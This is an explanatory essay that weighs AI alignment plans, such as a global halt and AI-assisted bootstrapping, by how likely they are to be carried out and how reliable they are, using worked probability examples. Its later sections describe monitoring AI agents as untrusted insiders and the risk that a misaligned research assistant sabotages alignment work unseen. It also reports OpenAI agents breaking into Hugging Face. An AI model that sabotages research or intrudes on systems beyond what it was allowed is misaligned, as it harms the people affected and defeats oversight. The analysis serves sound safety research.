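# Judging AI alignment plans by how reliable they are and how likely they are to be carried out

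## Two ways to judge a plan for aligning AI

An AI alignment plan is a proposal for getting from today's AI systems to far more capable ones without losing control of them. Plans differ in how likely anyone is to carry them out, and in how likely they are to work if someone does. People often conflate the two. Some of the plans that seem safest in theory need more cooperation between governments than exists today. Companies have already started on other plans, which need no treaty but may well fail.

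Aligning an AI system means making it pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) defines an AI's goals as misaligned when they are very undesirable from a human point of view. People worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the problem as "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?"

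Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that engineers do not write an AI's behaviour by hand. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that produce the behaviour, and nobody can adjust those numbers directly to give the system a chosen goal. Developers instead rely heavily on human feedback. People rate the system's answers, and training pushes it towards the answers they rate highly. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) identified the weak point of this method as its assumption that raters can tell good work from bad. A rater who cannot find the flaws in a large body of code, for example, may reward code whose flaws are well hidden.

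A plan has to produce a method that still works on systems stronger than any its inventors could test it on. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only at levels of ability where humanity could not recover from a mistake. A method that works is also of limited use if nobody can tell that it works, and OpenAI counted evidence that would convince other experts as part of the solution. The plan must also address other developers, because one laboratory's well-aligned system does not by itself protect anyone from a misaligned one that a competitor builds the following year.

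This is why people compare whole plans as well as single techniques. A sound technique can still go unused if the company is in a hurry. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about alignment, praised OpenAI for publishing its 2022 plan even though they disagreed with it. Their colleague Rob Bensinger explained in a post on their behalf that a plan forces a project to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where others can check them. One commenter pointed out that the plan seemed to need OpenAI to hold back each new model until the alignment work on the last one was ready, and asked what procedures inside the company would allow this. Studying human feedback as a technique would not have raised that question. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which proposes a controlled slowdown where governments hold AI progress to a monitored pace and use AI's help along the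 way, gives a simpler reason for drawing up whole plans: "you need to know what you're aiming for."

### The halt and the bootstrap

The best-known advocate of a long halt is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit where Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls a global halt to frontier AI development "the only sufficient response". Scher and colleagues, who belong to MIRI's governance team, drafted a treaty for it. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, a little below the scale of many near-frontier models of 2025. Governments would locate the world's existing AI chips, monitor their use, and outlaw the narrow range of research that leads towards superintelligence. The halt could last for decades. It would end when, for instance, alignment researchers had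 a years-long record of solving problems and experts agreed that the methods for superintelligence work. Because the treaty would keep AI from getting much stronger, people would have to do the research without advanced AI, which makes this a *halt-and-theory plan*. MIRI doesn't claim to have the theory yet, and the halt is meant to give researchers time to develop it. In the discussion under Bensinger's post, a member of MIRI's staff wrote that the institute had no organisational plan of its own for solving alignment, and that it would help fund any idea with "even a tiny scrap of hope".

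A *bootstrapping plan* uses moderately capable AI systems to do the research needed to align stronger ones, which then help with stronger ones still. OpenAI's 2022 plan, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, is the classic example. Its first stage was training on human feedback. In the second, models would help people judge work that is too hard to judge unaided; in one early trial, people who read a model's critical comments found 50% more flaws in its summaries. In the third, models would do alignment research themselves, and human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing it. The same reader who had asked about holding models back summarized the plan, rather unkindly, as "Let's first build an AI to make us smarter, and then try again." The plan assumed that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it. It also assumed that a system with human-level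 skill in the relevant fields would be enough, and that such a system would be easier to align than a general one. Leike, Schulman and Wu acknowledged that the weakest model able to help might already be too dangerous to use.

OpenAI turned the plan into a programme in July 2023. It set up the Superalignment team under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave it four years to solve the core technical problem, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to that share and that the company's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply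 with its other research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Schulman and Wu had also left by late August, according to Fortune (2024), so none of the three people who wrote the 2022 plan still worked at the company.

After the team ended, Leike (2026) restated its idea in *Alignment is not solved*, written from his new post at Anthropic, a rival laboratory. He argues that researchers should build a model that does alignment research as well as people do and deserves at least as much trust, then let it work out how to align superintelligence, rather than try to do that directly themselves. Anthropic has since had a weaker version of its model Claude repair alignment failures in an early version of a stronger one. Engadget reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target in October 2025 of an intern-level AI research assistant within a year. OpenAI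 announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met this target. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it hopes will work on alignment as well as on making AI more capable. OpenAI also admits there that it does not yet know how to get all the way to aligned AI that improves itself.

### What the two sides hold against each other

MIRI's side does not accept a plan that will probably fail. Scher and colleagues grant that AI might solve alignment for us if companies had a detailed plan for it and acted far more cautiously than they do now, but they still call the attempt "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes".

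Others answer that a plan is no use if nobody will follow it. A forum post called *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes this disagreement. Plan 1 is a strong international slowdown, and Plan 2 is making superintelligence go well through safety work. The post's typical Plan 2 supporter says that Plan 1 would be even safer, "but it seems very unrealistic to me". Its typical Plan 1 supporter is glad that someone is working on Plan 2 but has little hope in it. The argument had changed little by July 2026, when Plan A came out. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied "Not with that attitude" to the objection "Never gonna happen" in his collection of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

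Both sides of this quarrel concede a surprising amount. Scher and colleagues state that the political will for their treaty does not exist, meaning that governments and companies are not ready to accept the burdens it would impose. MIRI's head said the same to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca. MIRI therefore recommends that, if a halt is not feasible yet, governments start on an "off switch", the legal and technical machinery that would let them halt later. The companies do not claim that bootstrapping is sure to work. The two sides do disagree about how hard alignment is and whether leaders would change course if they understood the danger. But often they are puzzled by each other's judgments because one side is judging plans by whether they would work and the other by whether they will be carried out.

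### Execution probability, conditional reliability and fallback

Three quantities help distinguish the complaints. A plan's *execution probability* is the chance that someone carries it out, by a stated standard of what counts as doing so. Its *conditional reliability* is the chance of a good outcome if someone carries it out. Its *fallback* is the chance of a good outcome if no one does and the world does something else.

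Doctors quote two failure rates for the contraceptive pill, for example. The perfect-use rate covers people who take every pill on time. The typical-use rate is higher because it covers everyone who relies on the pill, including those who sometimes forget it. Perfect use corresponds to conditional reliability, which is how well the method works when people follow the instructions. The share of users who follow them corresponds to execution probability. The fallback is what people do after missing pills. Some use condoms for the rest of the month and others use nothing, which affects their risk of pregnancy. All three factors feed into the typical-use rate. An implant needs no daily action, so its two rates are nearly the same. In typical use, it can therefore prevent more pregnancies than a method that is equally reliable under perfect use but easier to forget.

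A chemist who wants to improve the contraceptive pill studies perfect use, but a couple deciding whether to rely on it should consider typical use and how consistently they would take the pill. MIRI's objection to bootstrapping concerns conditional reliability (whether the plan would work if carried out), while the standard objection to a halt concerns execution probability (whether it would be carried out). Neither objection settles which plan is better, because each leaves out the other quantity and both leave out the fallback.

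The comparison fails in one respect, because doctors can count pregnancies among thousands of users, but superintelligence will arrive only once. All three quantities are therefore judgments for an alignment plan, and sensible people can disagree widely about them.

Readers need some care to tell which of the three a given number describes. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that existential risk from misalignment can fall to 7% if there is political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. The 7% applies only if those conditions hold, so it bears on conditional reliability. Reading it as Greenblatt's overall forecast would mean assuming that the conditions are certain to be met.

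The fallback is the easiest of the three to forget. MIRI's *The Problem* holds that human extinction is the default outcome if governments do not halt development, so MIRI thinks the fallback for its own plan is very poor. An engineer who has high hopes for bootstrapping will rate the same fallback much higher, because bootstrapping is roughly what companies will keep doing without a halt. MIRI and the engineer could agree on how likely a halt is and how well it would work, and still disagree about how much the world loses without one.

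The words "by a stated standard" also matter, because without a standard people can disagree about whether a plan was carried out. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never specified how to calculate the 20% it had promised. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. The sources agreed that OpenAI fell short on any reading, but a vaguer promise or a narrower miss could have left that in dispute.

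### Who is choosing

Whether a plan is worth adopting also depends on who adopts it. A government can license or stop the companies within its borders and negotiate with other governments, but it cannot halt AI everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even an American president who wanted a global halt would have to include the chance that China would agree in the plan's execution probability, though a president, unlike almost anyone else, could do a great deal to raise that chance.

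A laboratory can pause its own training runs but not those of other laboratories. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A plan on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is written from the position of a single imaginary developer, "Magma", that wants to keep extreme risks as low as it can. Under the plan, Magma would scale its models aggressively, spend most of its safety resources on preparation, and raise awareness of the risks until AI speeds up AI research substantially. A long coordinated pause is one of several outcomes that Magma might aim for later. This advice differs sharply from MIRI's, partly because the two disagree about a lot and partly because Redwood's plan addresses a company while MIRI addresses governments.

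A plan may be chosen by a team within a company rather than by the company as a whole. The reader who criticised OpenAI's 2022 plan thought it irresponsible as the plan of someone in charge of an organisation building powerful AI, because work on AI research assistants would also speed up AI development. It made more sense to this reader as the plan of an alignment team that had no say over the rest of the company and was making the best use of research that would happen anyway. Later events supported the guess that the team lacked influence, as the Superalignment team could not get the chips it needed.

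Funders and individual researchers have even less influence. A foundation can pay for alignment theory, ways to verify a treaty, or tests of AI research assistants, but it cannot sign the treaty or run the laboratory. The overall merit of each plan therefore matters less to funders and researchers than how much their money or work would change one of the three quantities. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* observes that people tend to join whichever effort fits their view of how hard alignment is, and that the two plans are not opposed to each other. Someone who thinks a halt would be by far the safest course, but who is much better at engineering than diplomacy, may still do more good by working on the plan she trusts less.

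## How the two probabilities combine

The obvious way to combine execution probability and conditional reliability is to multiply them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that governments have a 10% chance of carrying out a long halt, which would then work 90% of the time. Suppose also that companies have a 90% chance of carrying out a bootstrapping plan, which would then work 60% of the time. The halt scores 0.09 and the bootstrapping plan scores 0.54, six times as high. On this ranking, campaigning for the halt seems like a waste of time.

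The 0.09 is the chance that governments halt and the halt then works. It is a bad score for the plan because it counts every future without a halt as a failure. Out of 1,000 possible futures, governments halt in 100, and 90 of those go well. In the other 900 the companies carry on, and if the fallback has a 60% chance of working, 540 of those go well too. The 0.09 leaves out those 540. Leaving them out is justified only if the fallback has no chance of working, and someone who thinks that bootstrapping works 60% of the time doesn't believe that.

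Counting all the good futures gives the overall chance of a good outcome, S. With probability e the plan goes ahead and succeeds at the rate r. With probability 1 − e it does not, and the world succeeds at the rate f:

S = e·r + (1 − e)·f

In the example, S is 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63.

S does not rank the two plans either. If bootstrapping is the plan and the halt is its fallback, then e is 0.90, r is 0.60 and f is 0.90. S is again 0.63, because these are the same 1,000 futures. S is a forecast for the world, and supporting a plan is worthwhile to the extent that the support changes that forecast.

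The same formula can be written as S = f + e·(r − f). The second term is what the possibility of a halt adds to the fallback, here 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. So multiplication works if the second factor is the plan's gain over the fallback rather than its success rate. Alek Westover comes close to this in an essay that compares two strategies, "pause" and "align" (a national project that builds superintelligence and works on its safety at the same time), by their feasibility and effectiveness. He defines effectiveness as how much a strategy would raise the probability of a good future, which is r − f. But he then rejects "align" because it would not bring existential risk down to an acceptable level, which is a different test. A strategy that raises the chance of a good future from 20% to 50% fails any strict standard of acceptable risk, but it is still very valuable if nothing better is likely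 to happen.

### What a little extra work is worth

Most people can only do a bit more work of one kind or another. Let that work change the three quantities by small amounts Δe, Δr and Δf. Putting the new values into the formula, subtracting the old S and ignoring products of two small changes leaves:

ΔS = (r − f)·Δe + e·Δr + (1 − e)·Δf

Campaigning for a halt, or negotiating one, raises e. Each percentage point added to e changes the overall chance of success by one hundredth of r − f, the difference between the success rates of the plan and the fallback. If r is lower than f, a successful campaign does harm. Working out what researchers should do during a halt raises r, which is multiplied by e because this work helps only if the halt happens. Most safety work at AI companies raises f and helps if there is no halt.

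In the invented example, one more percentage point of e adds 0.003 to S, one more point of r adds 0.001, and one more point of f adds 0.009. A campaign therefore has to raise e by three points to do as much good as research that raises f by one. The formula can't be used to work out how many points a year of someone's work will add.

These multipliers also change over time. Improving the halt looks unpromising now because a halt is unlikely, so each point of improvement adds only 0.001. If e rose to 50%, the same improvement would add five times as much, so research on how to run a halt can be a reasonable bet that politics will change.

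Some work raises more than one of the quantities at once. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between two rival powers that watch each other for secret AI development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater could catch up with the frozen frontier faster the longer the pause lasts. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring. In Gan's worked example, voluntary cooperation can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. An engineer who makes chips cheaper to monitor might therefore both raise the chance of an agreement and give safety researchers more time under it. But the model gives no probability that governments would sign. Even where cooperation is possible, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because neither side gains by stopping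 alone.

### Agreeing about the halt and disagreeing about what to do

Suppose a second person accepts the 10% and the 90% but puts the fallback at 20%. For this person S is only 0.27. A point of f still adds 0.009, but a point of e adds 0.007, so a campaign needs to raise e by only about 1.3 points to match one point of f. Both people give the halt the same chance of being carried out and the same chance of working, but the second has more than twice as much reason to campaign for it because they expect less from the fallback.

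Real opinions about the fallback differ at least this much. MichaelDickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, does not see how the risk of extinction on the current path could be below 25%, which would cap f at 75%, and thinks that success on that path would be luck. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the people who wrote that plan, gives a 20% chance of a great future if there is no slowdown. MIRI's view implies a figure close to zero. (A great future is a higher bar than survival, so some of the gap is about definitions.)

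A pessimist may also think that f is hard to move. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* considers the possibility that humanity's chance of success is a logistic function of how much progress researchers have made relative to how hard the problem is. The same progress would then raise that chance most when it is near 50%, and very little when it is near 0% or 100%. The curve's slope at a probability p is proportional to p·(1 − p), so research that would raise f by one point from 60% would raise it by two thirds of a point from 20%, and by only a fifth of a point from 5%.

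The table applies this to the invented example, with e at 10% and r at 90% in every row. The last column shows how far a campaign must move e to match a piece of research that would be worth one point of f to the person in the top row.

| Fallback (f) | Overall chance (S) | Gain from one more point of e | Points of e that match one point of f | Points of e that match the same research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
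| 60% | 63% | 0.0030 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 27% | 0.0070 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 13.5% | 0.0085 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Someone with the numbers in the bottom row would rather have a campaign that raises e by a quarter of a point than all of that research.

There are two complications. If the curve applies to alignment, it may well apply to politics too. Someone who puts the chance of a halt at 1% is then on a flat part of that curve, where an effort that would add one point to e at 10% would add only about a tenth of a point. People who are pessimistic about both alignment and governments would therefore find it hard to raise either probability. Also, f is an average over worlds where alignment is easy and worlds where it is hard. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* advises people who think doom more likely than not to aim their work at worlds that are better than they expect. A pessimist who does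 this can still find useful research on the fallback.

### Published calculations

Several people have published calculations about whether or when to build superintelligence, and most of them leave out part of the formula. *Pausing AI is positive expected value* assumes a 50% chance that superintelligence goes well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70% chance if the world delays it until 2100. It values a good outcome at 10²⁶ dollars and subtracts 1% for what people lose by waiting. Delay is then worth about 7 × 10²⁵ dollars, compared with 5 × 10²⁵ for arrival by 2034. Here r is 70%, f is 50% and e is missing. Because r − f is positive on these numbers, the calculation does answer critics who say that the benefits of AI make a pause a bad idea, but without e it doesn't show what a campaign for a pause is worth. If a pause has a 10% chance of happening, that chance adds two percentage points to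 the overall probability of success, rather than the twenty-point difference in the post's comparison.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, presents a more elaborate model of a laboratory that must first put all its computing power into safety research and then follow its normal path of development some months late. Because computing power has grown in the meantime, the laboratory can follow that path with a smaller share of its computing power and use the rest for safety. Under one version of this rule, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If avoiding catastrophe counts as a good outcome, r is 92% and f is 25%, a very large gap. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, and offers all these figures as a scenario, not as estimates. This model,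 too, has no value for e, because it assumes that the regulator adopts the rule and includes the rival country only as a deadline.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that nobody can halt AI development. S is then simply f, and the paper estimates how much society should pay to improve it. Even on the very low estimates of doom associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, society should pay at least 10% of consumption every year. This is a strong argument for spending more on safety, but it doesn't show that campaigning for a halt is pointless. When e is zero, improving the design of a halt doesn't change S, but raising e by one percentage point still raises S by (r − f) percentage points. Campaigning is pointless only if e can't rise above zero, which is a much stronger claim than that e is zero now.

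The formula leaves out the harm that delay can do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it goes well, so launching at once raises their life expectancy unless the risk of annihilation is above 97%. By this count, success after a halt is worth less than success today, because many people will have died waiting. If the death rate is constant and people have 40 years left on average, about 37% would live through a 40-year halt.

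With those figures, a 40-year halt that then works 90% of the time gives people alive today in the invented example about 490 more years on average, while launching now with a 60% chance of success gives them 840. The halt is more reliable but does worse, so by this standard a campaign for it would do harm even if it succeeded. If the fallback has a 20% chance of success instead, launching now gives 280 years and the halt does better. Where delay matters this much, r and f each need to be multiplied by the value of the success they lead to. The correction is small for people who give great weight to future generations, as the 1% deduction in *Pausing AI is positive expected value* illustrates.

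Bostrom warns that calculations like his assume that someone can set the launch date. A push for a pause may fail and still change the fallback. If nobody heeds a call for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the next warning will get less attention. AI companies may band together and cut off researchers who worry about safety. A pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military. A failed push may also have benefits, for example if governments fund more safety research because it is easier to accept than a pause. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that an ineffective pause can use up political will and leave the world with more computing power, which would make later progress faster and more dangerous.

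Campaigners should therefore count their effect on f as well as on e. In the invented example, raising e by three points adds 0.009 and lowering f by one point subtracts the same amount, so a campaign could make a halt noticeably more likely without making the world safer.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* looks for the paths to success that depend on the fewest conditions, without using probabilities. It discusses a report in which Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compare four scenarios and prefer building an off switch and then halting. According to the post, that path needs the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. Counting conditions roughly approximates e·r, since each condition is one more thing that can go wrong, but it works badly when some conditions are much harder to meet than others. A plan that needs five independent conditions, each 90% likely, has a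 59% chance of meeting them all, while a plan that needs only a treaty may have a 10% chance. The count also leaves out what happens if the conditions fail, although asking how many ways a plan can succeed partly accounts for this.

### The kind of world that signs a treaty

The difference between r and f is easy to misread, even with good estimates of both. The worlds where governments carry out the plan probably differ from the rest in other ways. Governments that can agree on a treaty and inspect each other's data centres are probably also better at regulating companies and responding to accidents, so some of their success would have come without the treaty. Similarly, in drug trials, patients who faithfully take even a placebo tend to outlive those who skip it.

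Suppose that in the invented example, 200 of the 1,000 futures have able governments. Half of these sign a treaty, and none of the other 800 do. Able governments succeed 90% of the time with the treaty and 80% of the time without it, while the others succeed 57.5% of the time. Averaged over the 900 futures without a treaty, the fallback is still 60%, so e, r and f are unchanged and the forecast of 0.63 is still correct. But where governments are able to sign, the treaty raises the chance of success by 10 points, not the 30 that r − f suggests. A campaign that gets more of these governments to sign therefore adds 0.001 to the overall chance of success for each point it adds to e. It has to raise e by nine points, not three, to match a one-point rise in f.

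The error can also run in the other direction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing. Each state's choice depends on whether it fears losing control of AI more than it values what it expects to get from the race. If leaders come to fear that loss because the evidence of danger is strong, treaties will tend to appear in worlds where alignment is hard. Those worlds would have done worse than average without a treaty, so r − f understates how much a treaty helps. Nobody has data that would settle which effect is larger. Capable governments and frightening evidence both make a treaty more likely, and a single accident could provide the evidence without making any government more capable.

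Anyone estimating the value of a campaign should therefore compare the same world with and without the treaty. Gan's simulations come close to this by running one model with and without the rule. Someone who asks how well things would go "if governments signed" is likely to picture an unusually sensible world and give the treaty credit for it. A campaign's value also depends on which governments it wins over. Those already determined to halt need little persuading, so the campaign wins over the waverers, who may sign a weaker treaty or enforce it less strictly.

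## What counts as carrying a plan out

A plan's execution probability and conditional reliability both depend on what counts as carrying it out. The campaign group PauseAI, for instance, asks for a global and indefinite pause on frontier development, which people often confuse with a six-month pause. The six-month pause is easier to get but would achieve much less, so a single figure for "the chance of a pause" is not much use.

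The same is true of bootstrapping. In the invented example above, companies carry on in 900 of 1,000 futures, and 540 of those go well. Suppose that in 300 of the 900 they hold back each new model until the alignment work on the last one is ready, and that 240 of these go well. In the other 600 they use AI to help with alignment but release models on a commercial schedule, and 300 of those go well. Here are e, r and f for three definitions of the plan, each stricter than the one before.

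| What counts as carrying out the bootstrapping plan | e | r | f | Overall chance (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies use AI to help with alignment | 90% | 60% | 90% | 63% |
| They also hold back each model until the alignment work is ready | 30% | 80% | 56% | 63% |
| They also end up without a misaligned model | 24% | 100% | 51% | 63% |

Each extra condition lowers e because fewer futures meet all the conditions. It raises r if the futures it excludes go worse than the ones it keeps. S stays at 63% because the condition changes only which futures count as carrying out the plan.

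The last row counts an outcome as part of carrying out the plan. A company can decide to hold back a model, but it can only hope to end up without a misaligned one. Taken to the extreme, counting outcomes this way produces the plan "build only safe AI", which has an r of 100%, an f of zero and an e of 63%, so e is just S. The plan is perfectly reliable but doesn't specify any action. Few people would propose it in those words, but a promise to release a system only once it is safe comes close to it, unless the promise names a test that the system could fail.

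The definition also changes the alternatives that the plan is compared with. In the first row, the only alternative to bootstrapping is a halt, so r is 30 points below f and persuading companies to bootstrap looks harmful. In the second row, most of the alternatives are careless bootstrapping, so r is 24 points above f and persuading companies to be careful looks very useful. Both rows are correct, but a government that could impose a halt needs the first, and a safety team at a company that will bootstrap anyway needs the second.

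A reasonable rule is to include in the definition only actions that someone can decide to take and an outsider can check before the outcome is clear. Everything else belongs in r, including whether alignment is a problem that AI can solve. Some cases remain awkward, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, because a company can decide to run the tests but not whether they will find those abilities.

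An estimate of e can easily use a different definition of the plan from the estimate of r. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the people who wrote Plan A give "Plan A (or something like it)" a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, also gives a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. Multiplying the 5–20% by 85% would treat every deal resembling Plan A as equally reliable, when the 15% estimate is only about Plan A itself. Kokotajlo is more careful in the interview, where he says he thinks people would probably solve alignment in time, but only "if we do Plan A really well".

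### Adoption, faithful execution and persistence

People can fail to carry out a plan at three stages. They may never adopt it, adopt it but do something laxer, or follow it properly but stop too early. Execution probability is therefore the chance that people adopt the plan, times the chance that they then follow it faithfully, times the chance that they persist for as long as it requires.

In the invented example, the 10% for a halt could be 25% × 50% × 80%, and the 30% for careful bootstrapping could be 90% × 50% × 67%. With these numbers, raising the adoption of bootstrapping from 90% to 100% lifts e only from 30% to 33%, while raising faithful execution by the same ten points lifts it to 36%. A campaigner for a halt would instead prioritize adoption, since it is the lowest of the halt's three factors.

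A halt-and-theory plan fails at the first stage if the United States and China never sign the treaty. If they do sign, one of them may run a secret project, or companies may look for algorithms that need less computing power to stay under the treaty's limit. Such algorithms are one reason MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as training runs. Even if every government observes the halt for ten years, the plan still fails if the theory takes twenty.

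The Plan A scenario deliberately skips the question of adoption. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast that it assumes the government follows its recommendations. Congress passes a transparency act before the deal with China, but Kokotajlo thinks the act doesn't really change the situation, so a country that stopped there would not have carried out the plan. Carrying out the plan faithfully would mean doing all new AI training in data centres that publish their activity and admit monitors from several countries. A company could try to train models secretly in the data centres that serve its customers, though Kokotajlo thinks limits on the bandwidth between chips would make this very inefficient. The plan could also fail to last. He describes a case where a conflict over Taiwan ends the deal after a couple of years, and the race resumes at a higher speed because the world has ten or even a hundred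 times as much computing power as before.

If nobody signs a deal, the world stays roughly where it was, but a deal that collapses late may leave it worse off. The fallback value f is therefore an average over different ways of failing, and it falls if more failures come late.

Bootstrapping can fail at all three stages too. A company may assign its AI researchers to making models more capable and leave alignment to a few people. It may use AI for alignment but ship each model before the work is done. Or it may be careful for two generations of models and then stop being careful when a rival gets close. Wiblin, summarising a 2025 interview with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, warns that competitive pressure "could be irresistible" once AI systems are improving AI.

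To judge persistence, we also need to know when a plan ends. MIRI's halt ends once experts agree that the methods for superintelligence work. The playbook for an imaginary developer on Redwood Research's blog ends much earlier, at outcomes such as a long coordinated pause or the automation of both AI development and safety work, when the human researchers can retire. A developer could therefore follow the playbook to its end and still face most of the danger, including whatever its AI successors do next. According to the playbook, nobody can follow it exactly, because developers must respond to new information. Faithful execution therefore can't require every listed step, because e would then be zero for any sensible plan.

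### How much AI research AI already does

Bootstrapping is nearly certain to be adopted in the loose sense. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (2026), every major AI company plans to use AI to make AI safe once it becomes really dangerous.

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how much AI research AI already does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes to track how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results. Anthropic graded internal records, such as Slack messages, on a scale that the research group Epoch AI devised. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development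 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None had reached the top level, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human involvement.

The share of work that AI leads is hard to measure. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that such figures don't account for how AI changes the work a company does. Suppose people at a company used to do 100 tasks, and AI now leads another 35 minor ones that nobody bothered with before. AI then leads 26% of the work, although people do as much as before. The rise from under 1% in six months is too steep for this effect to explain all of it, but it doesn't mean that AI has replaced a quarter of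 Anthropic's researchers.

The 26% also covers AI research and development in general. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a frontier model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. AI has made progress in research too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice was at least as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next step well in capabilities research isn't the same as doing so in alignment research, where it can be much harder to tell whether a step was good.

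No one has published the share of alignment research that Claude leads. The closest available figures show how Anthropic divides its computing power. Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about twice as high, at 12%, within the part of that research that AI drives, which is mildly encouraging for bootstrapping. But these figures cover only one week at one company, and it is unclear what they count. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the same 6–12% as safety monitoring, which is narrower than safety work.

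The supervision is largely automated as well. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Staff also look at the work they asked for, so they see more than those 50. Still, if a definition of careful bootstrapping required people to check what the AI researchers do, it would need to specify how much checking is enough.

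### Google DeepMind's approach and its conditions

Whether companies follow the careful version is much less certain. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens looks for the conditions a company's plan depends on. He chose Google DeepMind's plan, which he thought the best of any frontier company's and which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. He wrote most of his post soon after the paper came out in April 2025, and he notes that companies' plans may have changed since.

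The paper deals with AI up to the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model to have the right goals, with AI helping people to judge work they could not judge alone. The second is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and limited access, in case the training fails. Dickens finds that the plan depends on at least eight conditions:

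1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. When stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to work out how to handle them.
3. Google or somebody else can tell what level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests bring out dangerous abilities if a model has them.
5. Google can align the AI that does the alignment research, or can easily spot its misalignment, or doesn't need it to be aligned.
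6. Google will spend enough of its computing power on speeding up alignment research rather than on something more profitable.
7. An AI that is useful enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat.
8. AI that falls short of superintelligence can solve alignment.

The condition about pace is too strong. Shah and colleagues assume that AI's abilities will not jump when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They explicitly make no assumption about speed in months or years, because AI that does AI research could make the inputs grow very fast. This also changes the condition about time. They accept that people might have very little time to react, and they propose using AI to speed up safety research too. The plan therefore depends on safety research keeping up with capabilities research, however fast both move. In the near future, they expect AI to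 help both about equally, because both involve running experiments and building datasets, but they find the longer term hard to predict.

Dickens is right that the plan relies on tests of dangerous abilities, though these tests matter most for preventing people from misusing models. For misalignment, they support the argument that a model could not do severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues warn that this argument may soon stop applying.

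Dickens slightly overstates the plan's reliance on bootstrapping when he writes that the plan requires it. Shah and colleagues contrast their approach with OpenAI's, treating automation as a way to accelerate alignment research "rather than as the primary aim". But they leave superintelligence to future work, and expect that AI may have made human researchers obsolete before anyone builds it. At that stage, bootstrapping becomes "a key part" of safety. So Dickens's last four conditions, which concern bootstrapping, apply mainly to the later stage of the plan.

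For that stage, the paper's reasoning is stricter than Dickens's fifth condition. He allows Google to use a misaligned research assistant if people can monitor it well enough. Shah and colleagues argue that only the first line of defence makes bootstrapping possible, so the assistant has to be aligned already. Monitoring may stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm, but it doesn't make the model try its best to align its successor, and sabotage of novel research may be hard to detect.

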